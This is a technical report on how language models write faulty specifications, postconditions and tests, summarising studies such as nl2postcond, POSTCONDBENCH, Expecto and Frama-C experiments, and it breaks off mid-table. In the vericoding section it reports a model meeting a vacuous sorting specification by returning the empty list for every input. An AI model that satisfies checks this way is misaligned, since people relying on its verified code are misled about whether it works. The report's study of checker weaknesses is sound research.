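# Errors in specifications, postconditions and tests written by language models

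## What a specification is and how it can be wrong

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. Programmers write specifications and tests so that software can automatically check a program against them. Language models can now write both. If a model gets one wrong, a faulty program may pass the check or a correct one may fail it. Since 2023, researchers have measured how often models make such errors and what kinds they make.

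Here, *checker* means anything that decides mechanically whether an output counts as right. Examples include an assertion inside a program, a full formal specification, a test suite and the formal statement of a theorem to be proved.

Someone puts an intent into words, a person or a model turns the words into a checker, and a machine accepts the programs that satisfy the checker. Meaning can be lost before anything formal is written. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For [1,2,3,2,4], one reader expects [1,2,3,4], which keeps one copy of each number, and another expects [1,3,4], which drops every number that repeats. The request allows both readings, but a checker must either accept or reject [1,2,3,4], so whoever writes the checker picks a reading, perhaps without noticing the choice.

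A model may write only the program while people supply the checker, or it may write the checker from the text of the requirement, or write both. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) prompts a model to write the specification of a C function, look for requirements that the specification misses, refine it, write the code with the specification frozen, and repair the code if the proof attempt fails. Only the original requirement and the conventional program that gives the verdict come from outside the model.

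### The parts and the tools

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a specification as a relation between a program's input and output that leaves out how the program computes the output. Its *precondition* states which inputs are valid, and its *postcondition* states which outputs are right for a valid input. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) defines a postcondition as an assertion relating input and output that holds after any successful execution. In Python, a postcondition can be a single `assert` line.

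A test is narrower because it runs the program on only one input. Its *test oracle*, usually also an assertion, defines the right result for that input.

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that code meets its specification for every input the precondition allows. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, Frama-C verifies C, and Verus verifies Rust. A verifier can fail on correct code because the proof is too hard for it, so a failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is a language for stating theorems and writing proofs, together with a program that checks every step. In mathematics, the theorem statement serves as the checker, and the proof takes the place of the program.

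*Autoformalization* means using a model to translate informal text, typically mathematics, into a formal language such as Lean. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) extend the term to programs, calling it *specification autoformalization*. They call a specification *faithful* if it accepts exactly the behaviour that the informal problem allows.

### One sorting function, several specifications

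Take a function that should sort a list of integers. Given [3,1,2] it should return [1,2,3], and given [2,2] it should return [2,2].

A checker that accepts some wrong outputs is *too weak*. For a sorting function, an obvious postcondition is that the output is in order, meaning that no element is larger than the next. The empty list satisfies this whatever the input was, because it has no elements to be out of order. In *IronSpec* (2024), a paper on testing specifications, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues write this postcondition in Dafny for a sorting function that always returns the empty list, and the proof passes. They describe it as a mistake that many newcomers to verification make.

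Suppose the writer instead requires the output to be strictly increasing. The correct output for [2,2] then fails, because 2 is not less than 2. A checker that rejects some correct outputs is *too strong*. This one is also too weak, because it still accepts the empty list as an output for [2,2].

The specification must also relate the output to the input. Requiring the output to be in order and a rearrangement of the input is correct, provided that "rearrangement" accounts for repeated elements. Goldweber and colleagues compare the two lists as multisets, which ignore order but keep track of how often each element occurs. With ordinary sets, [2] would pass as a rearrangement of [2,2].

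| Postcondition | [3,1,2] → [1,2,3] (right) | [3,1,2] → [] (wrong) | [2,2] → [2,2] (right) | [2,2] → [2] (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Strictly increasing | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Strictly increasing and a rearrangement | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| In order and a rearrangement | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |

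Let R be the set of input-output pairs that the author meant to allow, and S the set that the checker accepts. The checker is too weak if S contains a pair outside R, too strong if R contains a pair outside S, and faithful if S = R.

A specification that is too strong is easier to notice than one that is too weak. The proof for a correct program keeps failing, and the developer wastes time looking for the fault in the code and the proof before eventually checking the specification. With a specification that is too weak, the proof succeeds and the developer sees no sign of the error.

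Preconditions work in the opposite direction. The more they require of the input, the less the specification requires of the program. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a search in a sorted array. The informal description requires only a sorted array, but one faulty specification requires a strictly increasing one, which excludes the valid input [10,20,20,20,30]. A program could then return anything for such arrays and still verify. A precondition can even be impossible to satisfy, for example if one clause requires more than 100 elements and another fewer than 10. No input is then covered, so every program meets the specification, whatever the postcondition. Such a specification is called *vacuous*. As *SpecRL* (2026) notes, a postcondition that is always true has the same effect. Vacuity can go unnoticed when it affects only one part of a long specification. Goldweber and colleagues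 cite a financial contract, already verified and in use, in which Notional Finance found a double-spending vulnerability in January 2022. Part of the contract's specification was vacuous, and manual inspection had missed it.

A model can also write a wrong specification by copying the behavior of a faulty program. Suppose a sorting function has a bug that drops repeats, so that [2,2] comes back as [2]. A model that sees both the request and this code might write "strictly increasing, with the same distinct values as the input". The faulty function satisfies that specification, but a correct one would not. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, call a specification *misled* when it describes what the faulty program does instead of what someone asked for. They distinguish this from a specification that lets the bug through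 only because it requires too little. Their framing also reverses the usual reading of a verifier's result, since a wrong program should fail verification against a faithful specification.

Most papers call these properties "sound" and "complete", but they disagree on which is which. For Lahiri (2026), a sound specification rejects no valid implementation and a complete one rejects the incorrect ones. Agarwal and colleagues use the words the other way round, as do Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*. In their usage, a sound specification admits only what is intended and a complete one admits everything intended. "The output is in order" is therefore sound but incomplete in Lahiri's vocabulary and complete but unsound in theirs. *SpecRL* uses the words as Lahiri does but measures specifications against the program rather than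 the intent, so the misled specification of the repeat-dropping function would count as both sound and complete. To avoid this ambiguity, the rest of this report uses "too strong" and "too weak" instead.

### Why a proof does not reveal the error

When a verifier succeeds on a program P and a specification, it has shown that for every input x satisfying the precondition, the pair (x, P(x)) satisfies the postcondition. This result does not refer to R, the set of intended pairs. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) notes that its proofs establish only that the C code satisfies the generated contract, not whether the contract captures the requirement. A passing test run has the same limit and covers fewer inputs. If the oracle expects [2] for [2,2], the buggy sorting function passes however many times the test is run.

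*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a study of models that write code along with a proof of it, includes an example of the empty-list trick from outside the classroom. The specification was meant to make a function sort a list and remove repeats. It required the result to be sorted and, for every number x, required x to be in the result exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the result. The model's program met this specification by returning the empty list for every input. The empty list counts as sorted, and it meets the second requirement because no x is in it or occurs once in it, which makes both sides of "exactly when" false for every x.

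*Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (Swamy and Lahiri, 2026) gives some idea of how often this happens in a larger body of verified code, a library of textbook algorithms built by AI agents. Swamy and Lahiri had agents write a small concrete test for each algorithm and try to prove, from the specification alone, that the test must succeed. Insertion sort passed because its specification requires a sorted permutation of the input, and the only sorted permutation of [3,1,2] is [1,2,3]. Eight other algorithms had gaps in their specifications. For example, the specification of hash table insertion did not limit when the function could report failure, so a function that always reported failure, even when the table had free space, would have met it. The remaining 44 algorithms showed no gap, though Swamy and Lahiri warn that tests this small could have missed some. A person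 also still has to judge whether the expected output in each test is correct.

### What studies use in place of intent

No mechanical check can compare a specification directly with intent, so studies that count wrong specifications use a stand-in for intent, usually a reference program with tests, human labels or an LLM judge.

With a *reference program and tests*, a postcondition counts as correct if it holds for the reference program's output on every test input. Endres and colleagues use this method and state that it assumes the tests are comprehensive enough to approximate all legal inputs. The method misses errors that appear only on untested inputs. It also accepts only the reference program's reading of an ambiguous description. For example, if the English could mean either deleting every repeated number or keeping one copy of each, and the reference program deletes them all, a postcondition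 that requires one copy of each is marked wrong. And where a task permits several right answers, the reference program may produce only one of them, so a postcondition that wrongly requires that particular answer counts as correct.

Tests that contain only right answers also can't expose a weak specification, since even a vacuous checker passes them all. A study needs wrong outputs too, which often come from *mutants*, or wrong versions of the program. Agarwal and colleagues took both kinds of test from the programming-contest site Codeforces, including inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's solutions. Of the specifications written by gpt5.3-codex, 76.6% passed when tested only on valid inputs and right outputs, and 57.8% passed when invalid inputs and wrong outputs were added.

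*Human labels* do not depend on a list of inputs, so a reader can catch a misunderstanding that no test covers. But readers also make mistakes. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, ran automated tests on 64 Dafny specifications that other researchers had graded by hand. At least three graded "strong" were too weak. One was for a function that finds the shared elements of two arrays. It required every element of the result to be in both arrays, but did not require every shared element to be in the result, so it accepted [4] when the correct answer was [4,5]. At least three more "strong" specifications failed because people had miscopied the tests, in one case giving 25 as the cube of 5. Even experts miss errors in specifications. Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification bugs across six real verified systems.

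Human analysis and tests can also give different verdicts on the same specification. Wang and colleagues classified 150 specifications both ways and found moderate agreement, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.51 and 0.57 depending on the model (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Some of the disagreement came from specifications that the automated method could not classify, and without those, kappa rose to around 0.7.

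An *LLM judge* is a language model asked to grade whether a formal text matches its natural-language source. It is cheap to run and can be used on any specification, even one that can't be executed. Agarwal and colleagues had gpt5.3-codex judge its own specifications, and it passed 49 (about a quarter) of 191 that compiled but were demonstrably wrong. A model that misread the problem when writing the specification may well misread it again when judging, though this experiment does not separate that cause from careless judging.

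Sampling several specifications and choosing the most common one can also fail. Dai and colleagues sampled 30 specifications from Qwen3.6-Flash for a function that returns the largest index at which a list descends, or −1 if it never does. Only five were correct. The most common answer, with eight samples, was too weak because it allowed −1 even for lists that do descend.

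## GPT-4 writes postconditions for Python functions

In October 2023 Endres and colleagues released the first large measurement of how well language models turn English into postconditions, a task they called *nl2postcond*. The models they tested are obsolete, but later researchers have built on their scoring method and still compare new systems with their prompts.

Endres and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and StarChat, an open model with 16 billion parameters, to write postconditions as single `assert` statements. The problems came from EvalPlus, a benchmark of 164 short Python functions, each with an English description and a reference solution. EvalPlus reuses the problems of an older benchmark, HumanEval, and adds many more tests, for an average of 775 per problem. The *base* prompt asked for a postcondition of the function, and the *simple* prompt asked for one that covers only some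 aspect of what the function does. They added the simple prompt after noticing that models given the base prompt often tried to describe the whole function and got it wrong. They ran both prompts with and without the reference solution and took ten samples per problem from each model for each of these four versions, which gave 19,680 postconditions.

### Two readings of "remove duplicates"

One of the problems is the ambiguous request to remove duplicates from a list. Here the programmer wanted [1,2,3,2,4] to become [1,3,4]. GPT-4 wrote assertions for both readings. One of them compares how many different numbers the two lists contain:

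```
assert len(set(numbers)) == len(set(return_list))
```

The input has four (1, 2, 3 and 4) and the intended output has three, so this `len` assertion fails on the right answer. It holds for [1,2,3,4], the output that keeps one copy of each number. Another assertion looks at how often each number in the output occurs in the input:

```
assert all(numbers.count(i) == 1 for i in return_list)
```

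This `count` assertion requires exactly one occurrence. It holds for [1,3,4] and fails for [1,2,3,4], because 2 occurs twice in the input.

| Output for [1,2,3,2,4] | `len` assertion | `count` assertion |
|---|---|---|
| [1,3,4] (intended) | rejects | accepts |
| [1,2,3,4] (one copy of each) | accepts | rejects |
| [1,2,3,2,4] (unchanged) | accepts | rejects |
| [5,6,7,8] | accepts | rejects |
| [] | rejects | accepts |

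Each assertion is too weak even for the reading of the description that it fits. The `len` assertion accepts [5,6,7,8], which has nothing to do with the input, and the `count` assertion accepts the empty list, which contains no number that could break the rule. Endres and colleagues treat the `count` assertion as the correct one because, by their measure, an assertion is correct if the reference solution never violates it. A programmer who sees both assertions can at least notice that the description has two meanings.

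### Scoring the postconditions

To summarize ten samples per problem, Endres and colleagues defined *accept@k*, the probability that a random selection of k samples contains at least one correct postcondition, meaning one that holds for the reference solution on every test. If c of m samples are correct, then

accept@k = 1 − C(m−c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With three correct postconditions among ten, accept@1 is 0.3, accept@5 is about 0.92 and accept@10 is 1. The reported figures are averages over all problems. A high accept@10 shows that a correct postcondition is somewhere among the ten, but a user without a reference solution still has to find it.

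Since `assert True` would count as correct for every function, the researchers also ran each correct postcondition against mutants. A postcondition catches a mutant if it fails for the mutant's output on at least one test, and its *bug-completeness score* is the fraction of mutants it catches. A postcondition with a score of 1 is *bug-complete*. Suppose `remove_duplicates` had three mutants: the first keeps one copy of each number, the second returns the list unchanged and the third returns an empty list. The `count` assertion would catch the first two, which leave a 2 in the output, and miss the third, for a score of 2/3.

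Programmers usually make mutants by changing an operator or two in a correct program. Endres and colleagues doubted that such small edits resemble real mistakes, which can be subtle and occur in code that differs greatly from the reference solution. They instead asked GPT-3.5 to solve each problem 200 times and kept the solutions that failed at least one test. This produced few mutants for some problems, so they requested another 200 solutions per problem and told the model to include an error. They then kept one mutant for each distinct set of failed tests, which left between 4 and 233 per problem, with a median of 55.

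### The cost of asking for something simple

Depending on the prompt, 63% to 77% of the postconditions GPT-4 wrote were correct, compared with 46% to 56% for GPT-3.5 and 20% to 25% for StarChat. With ten samples per problem, GPT-4 produced at least one correct postcondition for up to 158 of the 164 problems.

| GPT-4 prompt | Correct samples (accept@1) | Problems with a correct postcondition in ten | Average share of mutants caught | Problems with a bug-complete postcondition in ten |
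|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.63 | 144 | 0.85 | 61.6% |
| Base, with reference solution | 0.71 | 150 | 0.82 | 58.0% |
| Simple | 0.77 | 158 | 0.52 | 26.2% |
| Simple, with reference solution | 0.76 | 157 | 0.56 | 29.3% |

GPT-4 was right more often when asked for a simple postcondition, but its correct postconditions caught far fewer mutants. One problem is to write a function that replaces each run of more than two spaces with a single hyphen and every other space with an underscore. With the base prompt, GPT-4 tried to capture all of this in one long assertion. The assertion is too strong because one clause forbids two underscores in a row, which is the correct output for two consecutive spaces. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 only required the result to contain no spaces. That is correct, but a function that always returns an empty string would pass.

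The simple prompt is the better choice for adding assertions to existing code without false alarms. If the assertions are used to check whether new code is correct, an average of 0.52 means that a typical correct postcondition accepts about half of the wrong programs.

Across all the models and prompts, showing the models the reference solution made no significant difference to the correctness of their postconditions. The share of mutants caught rose by about 5% on average, just short of statistical significance. Endres and colleagues attribute the rise to assertions that reimplement the reference solution. Such assertions help when the code is known to be right, but an assertion copied from faulty code will not expose the fault.

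The scores also depend on where the mutants came from. GPT-4's simple postconditions (without the reference solution) caught 52% of all mutants but only 40% of those GPT-3.5 had produced by accident. Perhaps models make more obvious errors when told to make them. A study that uses only planted errors would therefore overstate the postconditions' strength.

The researchers labeled 900 of the postconditions by hand to see what they check. All 900 came from GPT-4 with the simple prompt and no reference solution. The researchers found nine kinds of assertion. A third of the postconditions joined several assertions with "and", so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

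| Kind | Example | Share of postconditions | Mutants caught: all | Mutants caught: accidental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type check | the result is an integer | 47.4% | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Arithmetic bound | the result is at least 0 | 30.8% | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Container property | the result is longer than the input | 27.0% | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Arithmetic equality | the first element is twice the input | 17.5% | 0.89 | 0.82 |
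| Implication | if the string has no "A", the result is false | 12.7% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Element property | the first element is even | 12.6% | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Format check | the result starts with "ab" | 11.2% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Property of all elements | every character is a letter | 8.3% | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Null check | the result is not `None` | 4.4% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Type checks were the most common kind of assertion and the weakest. The problem descriptions in EvalPlus include type hints, so GPT-3.5's wrong solutions probably returned the right type most of the time. Equalities were the strongest because they allow only one or a few values. The kind of assertion had no significant effect on whether a postcondition was correct, so type checks were no safer than stronger assertions.

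### Errors that thin tests miss

These correctness figures depend on the tests. If the tests for `remove_duplicates` contained only lists without repeats, the `len` assertion would pass them all and count as correct. Endres and colleagues checked for such cases during their manual labeling. They found only one problem where EvalPlus had accepted wrong postconditions, because it had no suitable tests with negative inputs. This affected 1.1% of the 900 postconditions. They also calculated that 7% of GPT-4's accept@10 results would have been false positives with HumanEval's much smaller test suites.

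*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) illustrates the same kind of mistake with a function that returns the largest number in a list. Suppose a model adds the requirement that the result is not negative. Every test with a positive number in the list will pass, and the error shows up only on a list of only negative numbers, such as [-5,-2,-10], where the function should return -2.

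They also had 24 models write full preconditions and postconditions for 40 tasks, adapted from HumanEval so that the models could not have seen them in training. They started with 603 handwritten tests for the postconditions, which reached every branch of every reference program, a high standard by the usual measures. They then generated another 1,662 tests automatically, partly by running mutants to obtain wrong outputs. The larger set exposed wrong answers that the handwritten tests had accepted, so tests can reach every branch of the reference program and still miss an error in the postcondition.

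Prasetya and colleagues also suspected that a single `assert` statement was too restrictive for a full postcondition, so they asked the models for a Python function that returns true or false and can use loops and helper functions. None of the 24 models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got all the tasks right.

### Real bugs in Java projects

Endres and colleagues also tried their method on Defects4J, a collection of 835 past bugs from 17 Java projects. For each bug, it contains the faulty code, the fixed code and tests that trigger the bug. They used the 525 bugs they could reproduce with Java 8, whose fixes changed 840 methods. GPT-4 and StarChat received the comments from the source file and as much of the surrounding code as would fit. Half of the prompts also included the faulty method. The models never saw the bug report. All the prompts were of the simple kind, again with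 ten samples each.

A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it passed every test on the fixed version and failed at least one on the faulty version. Across both models and both prompts, the postconditions caught 64 of the 525 bugs, or 12.2%. GPT-4 caught 47 with the better of the two prompts.

One of the 64 bugs was in a method that wraps text to a given width. Its comment states how many characters to display per line, but an error in the padding made some lines too long. GPT-4 had not seen the faulty code, but it wrote an assertion that no line may exceed the width. Another bug was a loss of precision in a method that reverses the direction of a line in space. GPT-4 required the new direction to be exactly the negative of the old one, which the comment does not state explicitly.

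The figure of 64 is generous because it pools 40 postconditions for each method and uses the fixed code to decide which are right. A developer looking for an unknown bug has no fixed code, so when an assertion fails, either the program or the assertion may be wrong. Even with the faulty method in the prompt, only 39% of GPT-4's single samples were correct. Many of the others did not compile, which makes them easy to discard, but only about half of the samples that compiled were correct. The experiment also used tests already known to trigger the bug, whereas a developer would first have to run the program on an input that triggers it.

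That last point matters for the comparison with TOGA, an earlier neural system that writes test oracles, because TOGA relied on an automatic test generator and had no access to the triggering tests. It caught 42 of the bugs considered, only 5 of them among the 64. The test generator never reached the faulty code for 52 of the 64. TOGA did better on bugs where the program throws the wrong exception or fails to throw one, which the postconditions did not cover.

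The researchers also ran Daikon, an older tool that infers postconditions from properties that held every time a program ran, on the 101 bugs that TOGA or the language models had caught. Only three of its postconditions distinguished the faulty code from the fixed code, and two of those were wrong. One was that a method always returns roughly 1 or 1.5, because it had done so in the tests. GPT-4 instead asserted that the method's result is not negative, which holds in general and catches the bug. This set of bugs puts Daikon at a disadvantage because it excludes any that only Daikon might have caught.

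### Newer models on code from real projects

The EvalPlus functions are short and mostly self-contained. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) applied similar measures to 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects. The methods averaged about 30 lines of code and 24 mutants each. Models were asked to write a set of postconditions for each method instead of a single assertion. A set counted as complete only if it was correct and caught every mutant.

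GPT-5 wrote a correct set of postconditions in 48% of single samples and a complete one in 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a correct set more often (63%) but a complete one less often (21%). With five samples per method, the chance of at least one complete set rose to 45% for GPT-5 and 29% for Claude. These results don't show that the 2025 models are worse than GPT-4, because the code is harder and the mutants are different. Method length alone makes a large difference. When Claude saw only the code, it wrote complete sets for 39% of methods under 20 lines and 8% of methods with 40 lines or more.

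Zhang and Zhai looked at 50 incorrect sets from the two models. In 54% of them, the model had misused the specification language, for example by referring to a variable before it exists. In another 34%, it had required something that neither the code nor the description supports. Adding a short guide to the language to the prompt raised Claude's share of correct sets from 63% to 81% and its share of complete sets from 21% to 28%, so only about a third of the correct sets were complete with or without the guide. The guide mostly removed errors that running the postconditions on working code would have revealed anyway. Such a run does not reveal postconditions that are too weak. In 78% of the missed mutants that the researchers examined, the postconditions did not constrain the return value enough, and often that value was a number or another simple type.

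Models can score much higher when they can try several times. *SpecMind* (2026) reports 99.4% correctness and 89.6% completeness for a method that has the model try postconditions over several turns, get feedback and decide when to stop. However, the method starts from the source code, so the scores measure how well the postconditions fit the code, and only indirectly how well they fit what someone wanted.

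### Assertions in the middle of a program

A postcondition checks only the end result. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (July 2026), Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen asked models to insert assertions, which they call *checkpoints*, at intermediate points of a correct program. Their example is a function that merges overlapping intervals and must first sort them by starting point. A faulty version sorts them by end point. Given [10,20] and [1,100], it leaves them in that order, and an assertion placed right after the sorting step fails because 10 is greater than 1. The failed assertion shows where the program went wrong, which a failed postcondition would not.

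Le-Anh and colleagues scored the assertions in three ways. *Syntax* is the share of assertions that can run. *Correctness* is the share of tests on which an assertion holds every time the program reaches it. *Completeness* is the share of mutants that an assertion rejects, counting only mutants where the changed line comes before the assertion and can affect it. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the largest of the three open models they tested, scored 0.89 for syntax, 0.63 for correctness and 0.26 for completeness. On average, its assertions missed about three quarters of the mutants they could have caught.

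The paper argues that checkpoints are harder than postconditions because the model has to follow the algorithm step by step. The correctness figures support this, with the 32B model reaching 0.77 for final postconditions on the same tasks. But completeness was no better for postconditions, at 0.24, so their position in the program can't explain why the assertions are weak.

Fine-tuning raised the 32B model's correctness for checkpoints from 0.63 to 0.81 and its completeness from 0.26 to 0.68. For the training examples, a teacher model annotated correct programs, and the researchers kept an annotated program only if every assertion held on all tests and, where suitable mutants existed, rejected at least 90% of them. The improvement suggests that the original model could write stronger assertions but had not learned to. However, the training selected for assertions that reject mutants, and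 the test measured much the same thing. Fine-tuning helped less with repairing faulty programs written by people, where the share of first attempts that passed all tests rose from 26.1% to 28.3%.

### Building a specification in pieces

In the 2023 study, GPT-4 either attempted a full postcondition, which was often wrong, or wrote a weak one. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, PLDI 2026) tries to avoid both problems by having the model write the specification in small pieces and checking each piece as it arrives.

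One example is a puzzle about a grid with walls in some of its cells. A bomb destroys every wall in its row and column, and the task is to say whether one bomb can clear the whole grid and, if so, where to put it. Expecto first prompts the model for an outline. The model writes a top-level formula using two conditions described only in English, "this is a valid position" and "a bomb here destroys all walls". Expecto then prompts the model to define each condition formally, which may introduce further conditions, and repeats this until every condition has a formal definition.

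Expecto starts checking before the specification is complete. Suppose the model defines a valid position by counting rows and columns from 0, but the puzzle comes with an example in which a one-cell grid has the answer "yes, at row 1, column 1". Expecto passes the unfinished specification and the example to a solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. The solver can give the undefined condition about walls any meaning. Under the model's definition, however, a grid with one row has no row 1, so no meaning makes the specification agree with the example. Expecto sends the definition back to the model with an error message, so the mistake doesn't reach the rest of the specification. It also generates three candidates at each step, so that it can try another if one fails.

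Lee and Heo used GPT-4.1-mini and compared Expecto with the base and simple prompts from nl2postcond. They tested on the EvalPlus version of HumanEval and on 127 harder problems from APPS, a collection of competitive-programming tasks. They made wrong outputs by shuffling the right outputs among the inputs. A specification passed if it accepted all the right outputs and rejected more than half of the wrong ones.

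| Result | HumanEval: Expecto | HumanEval: base | HumanEval: simple | APPS: Expecto | APPS: base | APPS: simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 103 | 86 | 83 | 59 | 24 | 21 |
| Too weak | 42 | 14 | 53 | 51 | 17 | 62 |
| Too strong | 15 | 17 | 16 | 11 | 61 | 26 |
| Failed both ways | 4 | 47 | 12 | 6 | 25 | 18 |

As in 2023, the base prompt produced postconditions that rejected right outputs, especially on APPS, where 86 of 127 rejected at least one. The simple prompt again produced many weak postconditions. For a puzzle about whether two squares intersect, the postcondition only required the answer to be "YES" or "NO". Expecto's specifications rejected right outputs much less often than the base prompt's postconditions did and passed more than twice as often on APPS, but 51 of its specifications there were still too weak. Lee and Heo expected this pattern because Expecto starts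 with a specification that accepts everything and adds requirements, and because the examples that users supply are nearly always right outputs, which can only show that a specification is too strong.

Some of the improvement comes from extra information and extra model calls. Expecto checked its drafts against three input-output examples per problem. Without them, it passed on 93 HumanEval problems and 40 APPS problems, still more than either prompt. It also averaged 19 model calls per HumanEval problem and 27 per APPS problem. The threshold for rejecting wrong outputs was also low, though Lee and Heo report that Expecto's results held up fairly well when they raised it to 100%.

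They also used Defects4J again, with one specification for each of 501 methods. Expecto wrote 42 that accepted the correct behavior and caught the bug, compared with 6 for the base prompt and 14 for the simple one. One of the faulty methods computes binomial coefficients and fails for large inputs because an intermediate result overflows. The simple prompt produced the assertion that the result is at least 1, which the faulty method satisfies. Expecto's specification caught the bug by defining the coefficient through factorials and limiting the inputs to the range that the comment allows. For 401 of the 501 methods, however, Expecto's specification accepted the correct behavior but missed the bug.

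## Specifications written for programs that may contain a bug

In most of the experiments so far, the model was given either no program or a working one. But people usually verify a program because they don't know whether it works. Wang and colleagues gave models a written requirement and a C program that might be wrong, and asked for a specification that Frama-C could check the program against. They wanted to know whether the specification would follow the requirement when the program didn't.

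### Why a successful proof can be bad news

Developers of specification generators usually treat a successful proof as the goal. *AutoACSL* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) has a model write specifications in ACSL, Frama-C's specification language, and revise them until the proof succeeds or the attempts run out. With Gemini-3, this produced complete proofs for 96% of 604 programs. The method makes sense if the programs are correct. But an incorrect program cannot be proved to meet a faithful specification, so if the revisions end in a successful proof, the specification must be unfaithful.

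Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, a and b, but always returns a. A model might write any of these specifications for it:

| Required of the result | Proof for the faulty program | Proof for a correct program | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a, at least b, and equal to one of them | fails | succeeds | correct |
| Greater than a and greater than b | fails | fails | wrong |
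| Equal to a or b | succeeds | succeeds | weak |
| Equal to a | succeeds | fails | misled |

The last column gives the names that Wang and colleagues use, in which "correct" means faithful. Someone who has only the faulty program sees two failures and two successes, but both successes are misleading and one of the failures happens for the wrong reason.

Yang and colleagues found a subtler example of a specification that no program can meet. The task was to return the first of the longest strings in a list. To express "first", the model required that the result's position be no later than that of any longest string. The specification applies this rule to every position where the result occurs. In the list ["a", "a"], the result "a" occurs at positions 0 and 1, so even a correct program fails because position 1 is later than position 0.

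### Contest programs with real mistakes

The programs came from CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest problems with solutions people submitted. Wang and colleagues used only solutions that gave wrong answers, leaving out those that crashed or ran too long. They rewrote each program to take arguments and return a result instead of reading and printing text, because Frama-C specifications describe a function's inputs and return value. GPT-5.4-mini did part of the rewriting, and the researchers ran the contest's tests to check that each program still gave the same answers, including the wrong ones.

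The final set covered 500 problems, with 500 correct programs and 903 incorrect ones. The programs averaged 33 lines, and nearly four in five contained a loop. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro wrote the specifications. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' thinking mode to keep the answers short, and they did not tell the models when a program was incorrect. A proof that took longer than 30 seconds counted as a failure.

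### Faithful but hard to prove

For the correct programs, the researchers compared three inputs: the code alone, the requirement with the code, and the requirement with only the function's signature (its name and the types of its arguments and result). The table shows how often Frama-C proved that the program met the specification.

| Input | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro | All three |
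|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 14.8% | 36.6% | 16.8% | 22.7% |
| Requirement and code | 14.6% | 25.2% | 15.6% | 18.5% |
| Requirement and signature | 8.2% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 9.3% |

When the model was given the requirement and the code, only 60% of its specifications had valid syntax, so the rest failed before any proof began. Loops caused much of the remaining trouble. To verify a loop, Frama-C needs the model to supply a *loop invariant*, a condition that holds before the loop starts and after every pass through it. When the model was given only the code, about 61% of proofs succeeded for programs without loops, 18% for programs with single-level loops and 5% for programs with nested loops. The signature was a poor substitute for the code because a model can't write an invariant for a loop it hasn't seen.

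It is more surprising that adding the requirement to the code lowered the success rate. One contest problem shows how this can happen. It asks for the number of cells in a rhombus of order n. The rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and each further order adds all the cells that share a side with the previous rhombus, which gives 1, 5, 13 and so on. The program correctly returns 2n(n−1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it wrote a postcondition with the same formula, and Frama-C proved it immediately. When it also saw the requirement, it defined the count step by step, as the requirement does:

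rc(1) = 1, and rc(n) = rc(n−1) + 4(n−1) for n ≥ 2.

The program satisfies this definition too, but the proof needs induction. If the formula holds for n−1, it also holds for n, because 2(n−1)(n−2) + 1 + 4(n−1) = 2n(n−1) + 1. Frama-C and its solvers did not find this argument automatically, so the proof failed.

The specification that passed only repeats the program's formula. If the program had used a mistaken formula such as 2n(n+1) + 1, a specification that copied it would have passed too. The step-by-step definition rules out that mistake, but its proof fails even for the correct program, so the user could not tell from a failed proof whether their program was correct.

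Models can do much better with more help. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) report in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced correct annotations for 98.2% of 110 Dafny programs. These models had comments, test code and up to eight rounds of repair using verifier feedback, whereas the models in the basic C experiment had one attempt.

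Some specifications that pass verification are weak. *VeriAct* (Misu, Ma and Lopes, 2026) gives the example of a Java method that switches letters between lowercase and uppercase. A model's specification for this method passed verification, although it only required a lowercase letter to become some uppercase letter. It would accept "Q" for "b", and any result for "B".

Misu and colleagues tested verified specifications against correct outputs and altered ones. On a benchmark of 120 methods, 87% of the specifications from Houdini, an older tool that fills in templates, passed the verifier, but only 2% accepted at least half of the correct outputs and rejected at least half of the altered ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of six language models, that second figure was 50%. On a harder benchmark, every model stayed below 11%.

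### Sorting specifications with tests

For the 903 incorrect programs, Wang and colleagues gave the models both the requirement and the code. A failed proof was now the desired result, but they also had to find out why it failed. They used E-ACSL, a Frama-C tool that turns a specification into checks that run with the program and stop it at the first violation. They ran each program on up to 40 contest tests, starting with those it was known to fail. A run was *right* if the program gave the expected answer and *wrong* if it did not. They then classified each specification by how many runs of each kind it accepted:

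| Class | Frama-C proof | Wrong runs accepted | Right runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | fails | under 60% | not considered |
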